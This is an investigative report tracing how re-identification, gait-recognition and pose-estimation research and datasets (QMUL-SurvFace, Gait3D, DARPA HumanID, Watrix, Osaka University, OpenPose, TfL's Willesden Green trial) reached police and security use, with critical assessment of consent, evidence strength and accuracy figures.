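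Cheng, Zhu and Gong (2018) then reused re-ID data for face recognition. For *Surveillance Face Recognition Challenge*, they wanted a large set of the small, blurred faces that real surveillance cameras capture. Filming one would have been too expensive, so they ran a face detector over 17 existing re-ID datasets and kept each dataset's labels. The resulting dataset, QMUL-SurvFace, has 463,507 faces of 15,573 people. They call the approach "cross-problem data re-purposing". Harvey describes the students as passing into SurvFace through DukeMTMC-reID, but Cheng and colleagues list a different version, DukeMTMC4ReID by Gou and colleagues, as their source. The data therefore passed from DukeMTMC to DukeMTMC4ReID to QMUL-SurvFace, and DukeMTMC-reID is a side branch.

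The detector found usable faces for 1,690 of the 1,852 people in the Duke dataset, 17,575 faces in all. Tomasi's statement that he never worked on facial recognition can be true even though footage from his cameras became a face recognition dataset about two years after the footage was released. The people who converted it needed only the published files from Duke.

The faces average 24 by 20 pixels, and few were good enough to identify anybody with the methods of the time. When the right person was always in the gallery, the CentreFace model ranked them first in 29.9% of searches, against 65.2% on a standard set of web photographs. A harder test included many people who were not on the watch list. With the threshold set so that 10% of searches for these people raised a false alarm, CentreFace, the best of five models, found listed people only 13.8% of the time. Cheng and colleagues published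 the dataset so that others would improve on these figures. Three years after Duke's takedown, *A Comparative Analysis of the Face Recognition Methods in Video Surveillance Scenarios* (2022) still described Cheng's dataset as the largest of its kind.

Cheng and colleagues discuss matching camera images against law enforcement watch lists. They also discuss checkout-free and "smart" supermarkets run by Amazon, Alibaba and JD, where a system has to track and tag customers whose faces it has never enrolled. One of the three authors worked at Vision Semantics. In the acknowledgements, they thank that company, a British government innovation project on video analytics for public safety, and SeeQuestor, which Harvey describes as a supplier to police forces including Scotland Yard and Queensland Police. Funding a dataset shows more interest in it than citing it does, but there is no sign in the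 public record that SeeQuestor trained its product on these faces.

Footage also went from government to universities. One of SurvFace's 17 sources is GRID, recorded by cameras in a busy London Underground station. Harvey and LaPlace (2021) report in *QMUL UnderGround Re-IDentification Dataset* that the UK Ministry of Defence supplied the video. GRID's website allows research but not commercial use, yet they found at least two projects with company ties that had used it, one linked to Microsoft Research Asia and one to UBTECH Robotics, a Chinese maker of household robots. Nobody who downloads SurvFace would notice that it mixes students who walked past an academic project's posters with passengers whose images reached researchers through a defence ministry.

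### Shoppers, pedestrians and café customers

Gait3D, the supermarket dataset behind some of the previous section's results, was linked to police use from the start. Zheng and colleagues took about 1,090 hours of video from 39 cameras, covering two two-hour periods a day for seven days. The cameras covered the entrance, shelves, freezers, dining area and checkouts. The finished dataset contains 25,309 walks by 4,000 people.

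The team had 1,090 hours of video, too much to sort by hand, so it used FastReID, an open-source re-ID tool from the research arm of the Chinese retailer JD.com. FastReID compared people's appearance across cameras and grouped the walks into 5,336 probable individuals. Human annotators then removed mistakes, and the team dropped anyone who appeared only once. FastReID was trained on several public re-ID datasets, which Zheng and colleagues do not name, so this dataset for recognising people by their walk depends on earlier ones for recognising them by their clothes.

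Zheng and colleagues had permission from the supermarket's management and write that all subjects were notified that the data was for research only. They don't explain how they notified thousands of shoppers, or whether people who objected could opt out without shopping elsewhere. Their release terms are much tighter than Duke's. They grant access case by case under a strict licence, and share silhouettes, joint positions and 3D body models but no pictures. This protects the shoppers' faces, though a silhouette can still identify someone when matched with another recording of their walk.

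Four of the six researchers worked at JD.com, and the lead author was an intern there, so this was a retailer's research in a retail setting. Yet they hoped gait recognition would help by "assisting the police to solve crimes" and finding lost people. They also acknowledged that better accuracy combined with large city camera networks could cause privacy and security problems. This is grade 1 evidence. The paper doesn't list the people whose applications for the data succeeded, so we can't tell from it whether a security firm or a police laboratory received the data.

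Market-1501, from 2015, is one of the most widely used re-ID benchmarks. It has more than 32,000 images of 1,501 people from six cameras, and Gou and colleagues list its setting as a campus. Neither they nor Zheng, Zheng and Yang mention any notice to the people photographed. The Sydney team laid out DukeMTMC-reID in the same format, Gou and colleagues copied Market-1501's test procedure, and an extension called MARS turned it into video sequences with over a million images. Cheng and colleagues took 9,734 faces from it for SurvFace, covering 1,429 of the 1,501 people, so most of the pedestrians in Market-1501 ended up in the same police supplier's project as the Duke students.

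Liang Zheng and Qi Tian, who helped create Market-1501, later made another re-ID dataset with security funding. *Person Re-identification in the Wild* (Zheng, Zhang and Sun, 2016) acknowledges the US Army Research Office, the National Science Foundation of China and the Data to Decisions centre. The army grant supported Tian's part of this later work, and it doesn't show that the army had any role in Market-1501.

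Brainwash, which shows customers at the Brainwash Café in San Francisco, has the weakest documentation of the group. The World Socialist Web Site (2019), a political news outlet relaying MegaPixels' findings, reported that the footage covered three days, that the customers had not consented, and that the video had gone online through AngelCam, a streaming service sold for home security. It also reported 11,917 video streams of 100 seconds each, which cannot be right for one camera over three days, since they would add up to almost 14 days of footage. It listed six countries where researchers used the data, including China, the United States and India, but named no company or agency. The report is therefore evidence that people were filmed without consent, but hardly shows that the dataset was used for policing.

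### Does supermarket footage work on other streets?

A dataset filmed in one shop would matter little to a police force if a model trained on it worked only in that shop. Zheng and colleagues tested how GaitSet, an existing method that recognises people from silhouettes, performs when trained on one dataset and tested on another without further training. The datasets included GREW, which contains natural video of 26,345 people from 882 cameras in an open area, and two sets of controlled recordings, CASIA-B and Osaka University's OU-LP.

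| Trained on | Tested on | Rank-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gait3D | GREW | 43.86% |
| GREW | Gait3D | 16.50% |
| CASIA-B | Gait3D | 6.90% |
| OU-LP | Gait3D | 6.10% |
| Gait3D | CASIA-B | 66.71% |
| Gait3D | OU-LP | 97.84% |

The model trained on Gait3D, the supermarket dataset of 3,000 people, ranked the right person first in nearly 44% of searches on GREW, where guessing would succeed about once in a thousand. The model trained on GREW's 20,000 people managed only 16.5% on Gait3D. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models trained on Gait3D generalise better.

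Part of the gap may come from the tests rather than the training. When GaitSet both trained and tested on Gait3D, it scored between 36.7% and 42.6%, depending on the image size. Models normally score lower on a dataset they weren't trained on, but the Gait3D-trained GaitSet scored slightly higher on GREW, which suggests that the GREW test was easier. GREW's creators had not released their test set for others to evaluate on, so Zheng and colleagues made a substitute from 1,000 people in the training set. Their comparison doesn't include a score for GaitSet trained on GREW and tested on those same people, which would show how much accuracy the model lost in moving from shop to street.

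Osaka University's gait collections include OU-LP, with 4,007 people, and two others with 10,307 and 62,528. The series covers set walking speeds, changes of clothing and carried bags. People who walk under such instructions know that someone is recording them, although Zheng and colleagues' summary does not cover what they consented to or how far that consent extended. A model trained on OU-LP scored only 6.1% on data from a real shop, but a model trained on the shoppers scored 97.84% on OU-LP, close to the 99.89% of a model trained on OU-LP itself.

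Footage of shoppers can thus replace footage of volunteers, but not the reverse, because a model used outside the laboratory has to cope with irregular walking, odd camera angles and people who block each other from view. Anyone building gait recognition for real streets therefore has a practical reason to film people going about their day, whose informed consent is the hardest to get.

A result of 43.86% is still a long way from a working police search. The gallery held only 4,095 walks by 1,000 people and included everyone being searched for, which a city search could not guarantee. The result shows that some of what a model learns from one supermarket's footage can hold elsewhere. But it dates from 2022 and comes from a silhouette method that later models have overtaken, so it is a poor guide to how well the best systems would do today.

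## How did gait analysis reach the police?

Police gait recognition software comes mostly from research on recognising people at a distance, which the US defence department began to fund in about 2000. Clinicians had measured how people walk for decades before any police force had such software, but their skills reached the police separately, through expert witnesses who compare footage by eye.

### From the clinic to the witness box

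The idea that people can be identified by their walk is older than the software that does it. According to *Robust Analytics for Video-Based Gait Biometrics* (2021), Murray and colleagues concluded in 1964 that gait could be unique to each person if every aspect of it were considered. Later biometrics researchers took only this published conclusion from them. None of the four transfer routes covers the reuse of a published conclusion, and no licence or customer check could have kept it out of a police laboratory.

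Expert testimony is a more direct link. According to The Debrief's *How Reliable Is Forensic Gait Analysis?*, a British court first admitted gait evidence in 2000. An expert compares footage of the offender and the suspect, looking at features such as arm swing, step rhythm and the angle of the feet. Britain's Chartered Society of Forensic Sciences accepts this only as support for other evidence, and only from qualified podiatric specialists, who otherwise treat feet and walking problems. This brings a clinical skill into police work without any clinical software.

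The Debrief also summarises a May 2025 review by researchers at the University of Seville. They found only nine studies, from 1999 to 2024, that tested how well experts identify people by their walk. Measuring joint angles, the method closest to a gait laboratory's, gave inconsistent results on footage like that from real crime scenes. Trained observers did better, though a small group of researchers produced much of the evidence.

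One checklist for observers, the Sheffield Features of Gait Tool, was tested on computer-generated walking figures. Examiners repeated their own answers 79% of the time (repeatability), and different examiners agreed with each other 73% of the time (reproducibility). These percentages don't measure how often the answers were right.

### Research to protect military bases

In September 1999 David Gunning, a programme manager at DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, described a newly approved study on identifying people from a distance. Daukantas reported in *Agency aims to ID from afar* (1999) that this would help guard against terrorists scouting buildings to attack. The attacks of September 2001 made the subject much more prominent.

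The work became a programme called Human Identification at a Distance, or HumanID, which *Trait of Gait* (2019) dates from 2000 to 2004. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, kept a copy of the official description, *Human ID at a Distance (HumanID)*. The programme was meant to give early warning of threats to American military sites and support "homeland defense". By the end of fiscal year 2002, its researchers had measured how well gait identified people on video and built a low-power radar to classify walks. The plan for 2004 was to combine face and gait in a round-the-clock system that worked at up to 150 metres.

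The Pentagon also paid for a radar project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which identified people 80 to 95% of the time, the Associated Press reported. If DARPA ordered a prototype, people's "gait signatures" could feed into Total Information Awareness, a planned surveillance system that would link many kinds of data. Congress had already barred using the system against American citizens without further review.

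Sudeep Sarkar, who worked on HumanID at the University of South Florida, put the limit of gait alone at 80 to 85%. He told SecureIDNews, in *Gait biometrics enable identification and authentication*, that gait could not identify anyone definitively but would help when combined with the face.

A patient walks where the clinician asks and will wear markers if necessary, but the security researchers had to identify people who were not cooperating. The University of Maryland, which ran its own project on identification at a distance, described the existing methods as relying on such things as ankle markers, plain backgrounds and a side-on view. Nobody had a general method for uncooperative people, so the Maryland team set out to build one. Most of the difficulty in gait recognition since then has also come from people not cooperating.

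Much of the research stopped when DARPA's money ran out, according to SecureIDNews, but the datasets and methods survived. *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Gait Recognition* (2022) divides the field's history into three stages. The second begins with HumanID, which the survey credits with valuable datasets and techniques, and the third is deep learning.

American intelligence returned to the problem in November 2021, when IARPA began BRIAR, the programme behind the FarSight system. IARPA's *BRIAR* (2025) describes a 48-month programme intended for uses including counterterrorism, border security and the protection of military forces. HumanID's stated purposes were much the same, but it aimed to work at 150 metres and BRIAR at 300 or more. Lars Ericson, then BRIAR's manager, told AFCEA, a military communications and intelligence association, that body recognition still lagged behind face recognition.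 IARPA's description does not name any agency that uses the results.

### Watrix and the claims of its chief executive

Watrix, a Beijing company, is the best-known seller of gait recognition to police. Its co-founder and chief executive, Huang Yongzhen, was a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose Institute of Automation incubated the company in 2016. Huang told the South China Morning Post that a DARPA study from the 2000s first inspired the work (*Chinese police test gait-recognition technology from AI start-up Watrix*). He did not name HumanID, but the date and subject fit.

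*Gait tech gaining traction* (Cheng, 2018) covered the product's launch for China Daily, a state-owned newspaper. The South China Morning Post interviewed Huang the following year. Most of what outsiders know about police use of Watrix comes from these two articles.

| Claim | Who made it | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 94% accuracy; an hour of video searched within 10 minutes | Huang | Cheng |
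| More than 1,000 hours of tests by public security officials; help in more than 20 cases | No source given | Cheng |
| "Intent orders" worth more than 135 million yuan | Huang | Cheng |
| Police trials in Beijing, Shanghai and Chongqing | Huang | South China Morning Post |
| More than 96% accuracy "at the laboratory level" | Huang | South China Morning Post |
| Identification at 50 metres with the face covered or the back turned | Watrix | South China Morning Post |

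Neither article quotes a police officer. The two accuracy figures do not show an improvement, because neither comes with a description of the test. A score of 96% is easier to reach when the software has to choose among 100 volunteers in a laboratory than among the 300,000 wanted people Huang mentioned. He said the software's database held those who already had a gait record, but did not say how many there were.

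Watrix was still active in gait research in 2025. *Human Identification at a Distance* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual international competition that the company sponsored. Huang co-wrote the paper, and Watrix supplied the software that cut the walkers out of the video. Sales to the police are harder to establish, because no public procurement record from 2024 to 2026 appears to name Watrix. This may reflect secrecy as much as a lack of customers.

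The trials in the three cities would be grade 4 evidence if a police force had confirmed them. The only source for them is the company, so the case is grade 2. It reaches that grade because a security firm clearly did build on research from a state institute.

The health uses of Watrix's software came after its police work. Huang suggested that the software could alert nursing homes when an elderly resident falls or is about to, help hospitals diagnose neurological problems, and serve physiotherapists and sports coaches. At the time, he was describing work with police on robbery cases.

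### Osaka University and the Japanese police

Japan has the best-documented police use of gait analysis. Yasushi Yagi, an engineer at Osaka University, turned to gait in 2003 after wondering whether the cameras he was developing, which see in all directions, could serve in security systems, according to *「歩くだけ」でわかること* (2018), an article by the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a state research funder. A summary of his research in *歩く姿で個人がわかる「歩容認証」* (Yagi, 八木) lists grants with similar aims, including one from 2005 for wearable stereo "surveillance" and one from 2009 that extended to preventing crimes against children.

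According to JST, police used gait analysis in an investigation in 2009, and it helped lead to an arrest. JST also reports that the National Research Institute of Police Science began trying out gait comparison in 2013, and that a court used it as circumstantial evidence in a conviction in 2016. Yagi wrote that after the first case his group received several requests a month for comparisons or help with investigations.

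The software extracts the walker's silhouette from each frame and measures how its shape changes over the walking cycle, which captures arm swing, stride, posture and left-right differences. *Gait Verification System for Criminal Investigation* (Iwama, Muramatsu and colleagues, 2013) describes a version for investigators with no training in gait. The user picks two walkers, and the program estimates the probability that they are the same person, taking into account image size, frame rate, camera angle and clothing.

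A probability of that kind depends on more than the footage. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{same}\mid\text{footage})}{P(\text{different}\mid\text{footage})}=\frac{P(\text{footage}\mid\text{same})}{P(\text{footage}\mid\text{different})}\times\frac{P(\text{same})}{P(\text{different})}$$

The last fraction is how likely a match was before anyone looked at the walk. Suppose the footage is 20 times as likely if the two walkers are the same person as it is if they are different people. If other evidence has already narrowed the culprit to two people, the probability that the suspect is the culprit is about 95%. If the culprit could be any of 1,000 people who passed through a station, it is about 2%. An investigator who reads only the number on the screen needs to know which starting probability the program used.

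Iwama and colleagues tested the system with one specialist and ten non-specialists, who got reasonable results on almost all the comparisons. The test used only five datasets, with two or three sets of comparisons each, so it is better evidence of whether officers can operate the program than of how often the program would identify the wrong person.

The method improved over the next few years. JST reports that deep learning cut the error rate from about 40% to about 4% when the two walkers moved in very different directions relative to the camera. In 2020 Yagi's team announced that it could identify people with 80% accuracy from a single image by reconstructing the rest of the walk. Accurate results had previously needed at least four steps, according to The Nation Thailand's *Japanese tech identifies individuals from glimpse of gait* (2020). In 2021 Osaka University's *Multi-modal Biometric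 Verification System for Supporting Criminal Investigation* described a system for ordinary investigators that combines gait with height and the appearance of the head.

Nearly all accounts of police use come from Yagi or his funders, but there is separate evidence that the police took part in the research. *Multi-modal gait recognition in the wild and its application to criminal investigation*, an entry in the public grants database KAKEN, records a project worth 43.8 million yen that ran from 2015 to 2018. Yagi led the project, and its investigators included three members of the police science institute. It built a database of about 60,000 people carrying objects. Together with the conviction, this evidence makes Japan a grade 4 case.

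The same group also does health research. In one test, people step in place on a sensor mat while solving sums on a screen, and software checks their stepping and answers for signs of cognitive decline. By 2018 the group had installed the system in three homes for the elderly, with the consent of the residents and their guardians, and hoped to detect mild impairment before it became dementia.

The team's work on older people's cognition was an addition to its security research. The main project, from 2010 to 2017, aimed to read people's intentions, state of mind and relationships from their walk. Yagi (八木) writes in the final report, *歩容意図行動モデルに基づいた人物行動解析と心を写す情報環境の構築*, that the team took up the work on cognition at an adviser's suggestion. Yagi was also considering whether software could spot would-be shoplifters, who look at cameras and staff more than other customers do.

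Both uses draw on similar measurements, so a health project could in principle improve the police software later. But there is no sign that the care-home recordings went to the police, who had already been using the gait software for years when the homes got theirs. Visitors to a science museum in Tokyo supplied some of the group's walking data.

### Behavioural research software in China

Noldus Information Technology, a Dutch company, sells software to researchers who study behaviour. In September 2020 Amnesty International's *EU companies selling surveillance tools to China's human rights abusers* reported that China's Ministry of Public Security and Chinese universities with links to the police used the company's FaceReader program, which classifies facial expressions as emotions such as anger, happiness and sadness. Noldus had also sold its technology to at least two universities in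 Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghurs, between 2012 and 2018. One of them, Shihezi University, received The Observer XT, a behaviour analysis program, in 2012. The university comes under the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state body with security duties.

Noldus cooperated with Amnesty International's investigation. According to Technology Times' *Dutch company sells advance surveillance technology to China*, which relays Amnesty's account, Noldus had removed face recognition and ethnicity recognition from FaceReader in July 2019 and had since taken steps to prevent harm to human rights. Amnesty nevertheless said that neither Noldus nor the two other companies it investigated had clearly explained what checks they made before selling.

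In this case, research software did reach a police ministry, through a company's sales. It is weaker evidence of surveillance, because Amnesty's findings do not show what the ministry did with FaceReader. Using it to read the faces of people under watch would count as state surveillance as defined here, but using it to study facial expressions at a police academy would not. Neither program identifies anyone by their walk, so the Noldus case is evidence that research tools are sold to security bodies, but not evidence about gait recognition.

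### How accurate is gait recognition now?

Scores on public tests have risen a long way since Zheng and colleagues reported 53.2% on Gait3D, the supermarket dataset, in 2022. *Learning Geometric Invariance for Gait Recognition* (2026) reports rank-1 accuracy of 76.7% on Gait3D and 81.0% on GREW, the dataset recorded by 882 cameras. *BarbieGait* (2026) reports almost the same figures for a different method.

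Clothing varies little in both datasets, which makes them easier than a police search. *GaitSnippet* (2025) notes that the GREW cameras filmed for a single day. A recogniser can therefore get some of its score from the outline of a coat. *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (2026) reports 64.8% on the part of another dataset, SUSTech1K, where people had changed clothes. BiggerGait reached a much higher 89.8% on CCPG after a full change of outfit, but CCPG contains only 200 people and half of them are used for training, so the software was choosing among 100.

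Scimex's *Walk this way* describes a study of more than 700 people who walked on pressure pads instead of past a camera. Accuracy ranged from 52% to 100%, depending partly on footwear, speed and body mass.

The highest recent score comes from the competition that Watrix sponsored. The organisers gave each team one labelled walk for each of 859 people and asked them to match another walk by each person, with differences in clothing, bags and camera angle. Teams had to train on other data. A team from Fujitsu won with 94.2%, or about 50 mistakes, and the ninth-placed team scored 77.6%. Fujitsu trained its entry partly on Gait3D, the dataset of the supermarket's shoppers.

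Everyone to be matched was in the gallery and appeared exactly once. The fourth-placed team took advantage of this by limiting how many walks its software could assign to the same person. That works in a competition, but a detective with footage of a crowd does not know who is in it or how often. Ma and colleagues themselves write that gait recognition systems "still struggle to deliver robust accuracy" in realistic deployments.

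Camera makers also report their own results. *Dahua AI Gait Recognition Breaks CASIA-B Gait Records*, an article in the Australian security magazine SEN, repeats the Chinese company Dahua's accuracy figures of 97.4% for normal walking, 94.0% with a bag and 87.0% in a coat. CASIA-B covers 124 people and is named after the institute that incubated Watrix. The article is grade 2 evidence that an academic gait dataset is useful to a surveillance company, but it gives little indication of how Dahua's cameras would perform on a street.

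BRIAR is closer to real conditions because some of the people in its searches are not in the gallery. With faces visible, Liu and colleagues found that FarSight's gait module was better than its face module at producing a shortlist of 20 that included the right person. The face module's shortlist did so in 80.0% of searches. The face module was better at raising alerts. With false alarms held to 1%, it missed 57.1% of the people who were in the gallery, while the gait module missed about three-quarters.

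If a camera system with that gait module watched 10,000 strangers and 10 wanted people go by, it would raise about 100 false alarms and catch two or three of the wanted people. With the face and body modules added, it would catch five or six, but only three if the faces were hidden, which is when gait recognition is supposed to be useful. Searching a national watch list, which is far longer than the galleries in these tests, would be harder still. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) describes identification from the air as very challenging "even for humans".

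So the present software is better suited to an investigator who has time to check 20 candidates than to a live alarm, and the few public reports from the field mostly describe investigations. In October 2026 police in Nagpur, India, arrested a man within four days of an attack on an 82-year-old woman in her home. The Hitavada's *Walking style analysis helps cops nab attacker* (2026) reports that they identified him by his walking style in footage from more than 80 cameras, and that they also used "AI tools and technical data". It is unclear from the article whether software or officers compared the walks, so it is good evidence that police use gait but adds little about gait recognition. The arrest also does not show that the match was right.

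Gait analysis led to a false accusation in the United States, made by a news outlet rather than the police. In November 2025 The Blaze named a former police officer as the person who had planted pipe bombs in Washington in January 2021. A computer program had rated her gait a 94% match, and an analyst raised this to 98%. The Blaze later retracted the article, as Mediaite's *Thomas Massie Accuses FBI of Arresting Wrong Man* reports. In December the FBI arrested a man it said it had traced through number-plate data and phone mast records.

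The 94% measured how similar two walks were, in a comparison with one chosen suspect. It was not a probability of guilt, though it looks like one, and it did not show how many other people in Washington would have scored as high.

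## How did sports tracking and pose estimation reach security work?

Sports tracking mostly does not appear to have reached security work. There is no clear public case of a police force using a tracking system built for athletes, and two of the best-known systems came to sport from defence work. Pose estimation has a stronger connection to security, since researchers and companies have used it to look for violent or suspicious people. However, they usually wrote that software for security from the start and took only some parts from civil research.

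### From missile tracking to basketball and cricket

For several years the National Basketball Association (NBA) tracked its players with SportVU, a system of cameras in the catwalks above each arena that captured their movements thousands of times a minute. According to a 2017 Wall Street Journal article by Cohen, two Israelis, Miky Tamir and Gal Oz, invented it. Tamir had a doctorate in physics and decades of experience working for defence contractors on drones, satellites and computer imaging. Oz had spent ten years in an Israeli army unit that did "visual-intelligence-related work".

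*Vision system tracks player movement, stamina*, an article in the trade magazine Vision Systems Design, goes further than Cohen and claims that the cameras themselves came from missile tracking. Cohen's account is safer, because Tamir's career explains how he knew to build such a system but does not show that missile-tracking hardware was ever installed above a basketball court.

Hawk-Eye, which tracks the ball in cricket and tennis and predicts its flight, has better-documented military origins, although accounts differ on which project it came from. Paul Hawkins developed it at Roke Manor Research, a British company that belonged to Siemens. Firth notes in *Eye on the future* that Roke also developed Ptarmigan, the British Army's communications system. Tester writes in *Hawk Eye* that Hawkins started from RAPiD, a single-camera system Roke had used to track missile trajectories during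 the Gulf War, and extended it to track a ball in three dimensions with several cameras. *Playing the Field*, from How We Get To Next, instead traces the ball tracking to a project for training fighter pilots.

Tester adds that RAPiD grew out of civil robotics. If that is right, the technique went from civil robots to missiles to cricket, so whether Hawk-Eye's origin is civil or military depends on how far back one looks.

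Hawk-Eye and SportVU would be of little use to the police as they stand. Hawk-Eye follows a ball, and SportVU tracked ten known players from cameras fixed above a court, whereas street cameras film strangers from the side. A force that wanted to follow people would do better with re-ID software, which is designed for that kind of footage.

### Amazon and Fujitsu

Sports tracking tools are more likely to reach the police through a large company that sells similar tools to many kinds of customer than through a specialist. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, offered a feature called people pathing in Rekognition, its service for analysing images and video. According to AWS's *People pathing*, the feature tracked each person's position in the frame over the course of a stored video and returned facial landmarks, such as the position of the left eye, when it detected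 them. The analysis ran in the background and customers collected the results later, so the feature could not trigger a live alarm.

AWS's *Transitioning from Amazon Rekognition people pathing* lists three uses for the feature: studying how customers move through shops, following players across a field or court, and checking that factory workers follow safety rules. The list omits policing, but this is weak evidence that police didn't use the feature, because AWS wrote the list while announcing its retirement and had no reason to mention controversial customers. Still, nobody has documented a police user, so people pathing does not reach even grade 1. AWS closed it to new customers in October 2024 and to everyone else a year later.

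Network Rail, the state-owned company that runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, did use another part of Rekognition. It photographed passengers at ticket barriers in stations including London Euston and Leeds, and used Rekognition to estimate their age and gender from the images. The Independent's *Network Rail denies using AI cameras to detect passengers’ emotions* reports that company documents also discussed reading emotions, to "measure satisfaction" and raise advertising revenue. Network Rail said that no emotion analysis took place and that the age and gender analysis had ended. The company used the system to study its customers, not to identify or search for anyone.

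Fujitsu, whose team won the gait recognition competition described in the previous section, looks like a better candidate because it has sold body analysis to both sport and security. Fujiwara and Ito (2018), in *ICT-based Judging Support System for Artistic Gymnastics*, describe a Fujitsu system that measures gymnasts with 3D sensing to help judges score them. They open with the problem of ageing, citing a projection that about a third of Japan's population will be elderly by 2035, and present sport as one way to keep people healthy for longer.

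Fujitsu's security work uses a behaviour-analysis technology called Actlyzer. In January 2021 Fujitsu announced a model that recognises complex behaviour from a person's joint positions, and planned to add it to Actlyzer, which already recognised 100 basic behaviours. Fujitsu's *Suspicious Behavior Detection* uses Actlyzer to detect people who wander, look around, trespass or commit crimes, and its dashboard estimates how risky and urgent each event is. In March 2025 Fujitsu renamed a related product for shops, town management and public security from GREENAGES Citywide Surveillance to Fujitsu Computer Vision.

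These products show that one supplier markets the same behaviour analysis to shopkeepers and to people responsible for public security, which is grade 2 evidence for a retail link. They don't show that any of the technology came from gymnastics. Fujitsu owns both lines of work, and both analyse body position, but showing a transfer would take further evidence, such as a paper that reports using the judging system's model or data in Actlyzer. The gymnastics system also depended on 3D sensing, while Actlyzer works from camera footage, so Fujitsu could not simply have reused the measuring part.

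The state body named among Fujitsu's crime-prevention examples is the city government of Amagasaki, in Hyogo Prefecture, rather than a police force. The project there estimates the state of mind of someone talking on the telephone from their facial expressions and pulse, and doesn't use joint positions.

### OpenPose and the problem of crowds

Pose estimation could reach security work through published code, without any company selling it. The best-known example began at Carnegie Mellon University. *Realtime Multi-Person 2D Pose Estimation using Part Affinity Fields* (Cao, Simon and colleagues, 2016) described a way to find the joints of many people in one picture at once. The team's code became the OpenPose library, which they described in *OpenPose* (2018).

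Finding joints in a crowd is the easier half of the problem. If six people stand close together, the software may find six left elbows and six left wrists, and it then has to work out which wrist belongs to which elbow. Cao and colleagues trained one network to produce two kinds of output. The first marks where each type of joint probably is. The second, the part affinity field, gives every point on a limb a small arrow that points along the limb, and gives points elsewhere an arrow of length zero. To test whether an elbow at $d_1$ and a wrist at $d_2$ belong together, the software adds up how well the arrows agree with the straight line between them:

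$$E=\int_0^1 L\big(p(u)\big)\cdot\frac{d_2-d_1}{\lVert d_2-d_1\rVert}\,du$$

Here $p(u)$ is the point a fraction $u$ of the way from elbow to wrist, and $L$ is the arrow at that point. Suppose the woman in the green coat has her elbow at (0, 0) and her wrist at (3, 4), so the line between them has direction (0.6, 0.8). If the arrows on her forearm are also (0.6, 0.8), each point contributes 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, the highest possible score. A line from her elbow to a stranger's wrist at (5, 0) crosses mostly background, where the arrows are zero, so it scores close to 0. The software keeps the best-scoring pairs and builds each skeleton limb by limb.

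The older approach found each person first and then ran a pose model on each one, so ten people took about five times as much pose computation as two. Cao and colleagues ran their network once per image and report real-time speed regardless of the number of people. Their method won the 2016 keypoints challenge on COCO, a public image collection that many vision researchers use for training and testing.

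OpenPose's speed in crowds helps a coach watching two football teams and would also help police watching a square. Cao and colleagues name no application in their summary of the method. There is no solid public evidence that a police system or commercial security product contains OpenPose, so this case gets no grade. Such use is plausible because the code was easy to obtain, but it would leave few traces outside the company that did it.

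### A drone that looks for violence

*Eye in the Sky* (Singh, Patil and Omkar, 2018) describes a drone system that uses pose estimation to detect violent people in public places. The researchers designed it for law enforcement rather than adapting a sports tool, and they built their own pose network instead of using OpenPose.

The team filmed 25 volunteers aged 18 to 25 from a small Parrot drone hovering 2 to 8 metres up. The volunteers acted out punching, stabbing, shooting, kicking and strangling. The 2,000 images contain 10,863 human figures, of which 5,124 are doing something violent. The drone sent its pictures to Amazon's cloud, where the software worked in three stages:

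1. A detector that its developers had trained on COCO's everyday photographs drew a box around each person. It found 97.2% of them.
2. The pose network located 14 points on each body, from head to ankles.
3. A classifier looked at the angles between the limbs and chose one of six labels, the five violent acts or "neutral".

The first stage is an example of civil data in security research, because COCO's 80 categories cover ordinary objects. The team also tested existing networks from an Oxford group that had worked on human gestures. The best of these placed 83.4% of the body points within five pixels, only about four percentage points below the new network's 87.6%.

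The system labelled people with 88.8% accuracy overall. Accuracy ranged from 94% for kicking to 82% for shooting, and fell from 94.1% in images with one violent person to 84.0% in images with five. Speed fell from 16 frames a second with two people in view to 5 with ten, as expected when the pose model runs separately on each person.

The scores are weak evidence of how the software would perform on a real crowd. Singh and colleagues divided the figures at random between training and testing. Because the collection had only 25 actors, the software had almost certainly seen the same people in training, staging the same fights. It also judged each still image separately, and a punch and a wave can look alike for an instant. The wrist would help most to tell them apart, but it was the hardest point to locate. The network placed it within five pixels only about 60% of the time.

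The mix of people in the test matters even more. Nearly half the figures were violent, and Singh and colleagues don't separately report how often the system wrongly flagged peaceful people. In a real crowd, where few people are violent, false alarms could far outnumber correct ones, as with the gait alarms in the previous section.

The study is grade 1 evidence. Its purpose was policing, but there is no sign that a police force flew the system.

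### Behaviour alerts at Willesden Green

The fullest public record of behaviour detection in everyday use comes from a London Underground station. Between October 2022 and September 2023, Transport for London (TfL) ran software on the existing cameras at Willesden Green, in north-west London. The project grew out of customer safety work. Virgin Media O2, a telecoms company that had delivered a similar system for Network Rail, offered the idea to TfL's safety group. The project does not appear to have used any sports software.

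TfL's review of the trial, *Smart Stations*, explains how staff narrowed 77 possible uses to 11. The software looked for people who fell, entered closed areas, lingered on a platform or dodged the fare, and for crowds, wheelchairs, litter and weapons. TfL based some of the time limits on how people had behaved before suicide attempts on its network. An alert with a picture went to a supervisor's screen or tablet, and the supervisor decided what to do.

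The system generated more than 44,000 alerts. It sent over 19,000 of them to supervisors, about 55 a day, and logged the rest for analysis. TfL's counts include staged tests.

| Trigger | Alerts | Problems and results |
|---|---|---|
| Fare evasion | Over 26,000 | Flagged parents going through the gates with children; TfL then excluded anyone shorter than the gate |
| Entering closed areas | Just over 7,000 | Flagged train drivers leaving trains that ended there; TfL dropped one gate |
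| Standing over the yellow line for 30 seconds | 2,194 | Alerts led to over 300 extra loudspeaker warnings |
| Sitting on a bench for 10 minutes | 1,953 | Strong sunlight threw shadows over benches and upset some detections |
| Unfolded bikes and e-scooters | 644 | Confused e-scooters with children's scooters; TfL switched it off |
| Raised arms | 66 | No violence against staff reported at the station |
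| Weapons | 6 | No real weapons reported |

TfL did not have enough training data for an aggression trigger, so it replaced it with one for raised arms, a gesture that often accompanies aggression. This is the part of the trial most similar to the drone study, although TfL does not explain whether the software located people's joints or simply learned what raised arms look like. O'Malley points out in *Test tube* that people also raise their arms for harmless reasons. TfL found that staff could also use the trigger to call for help if they felt threatened and could not reach a radio.

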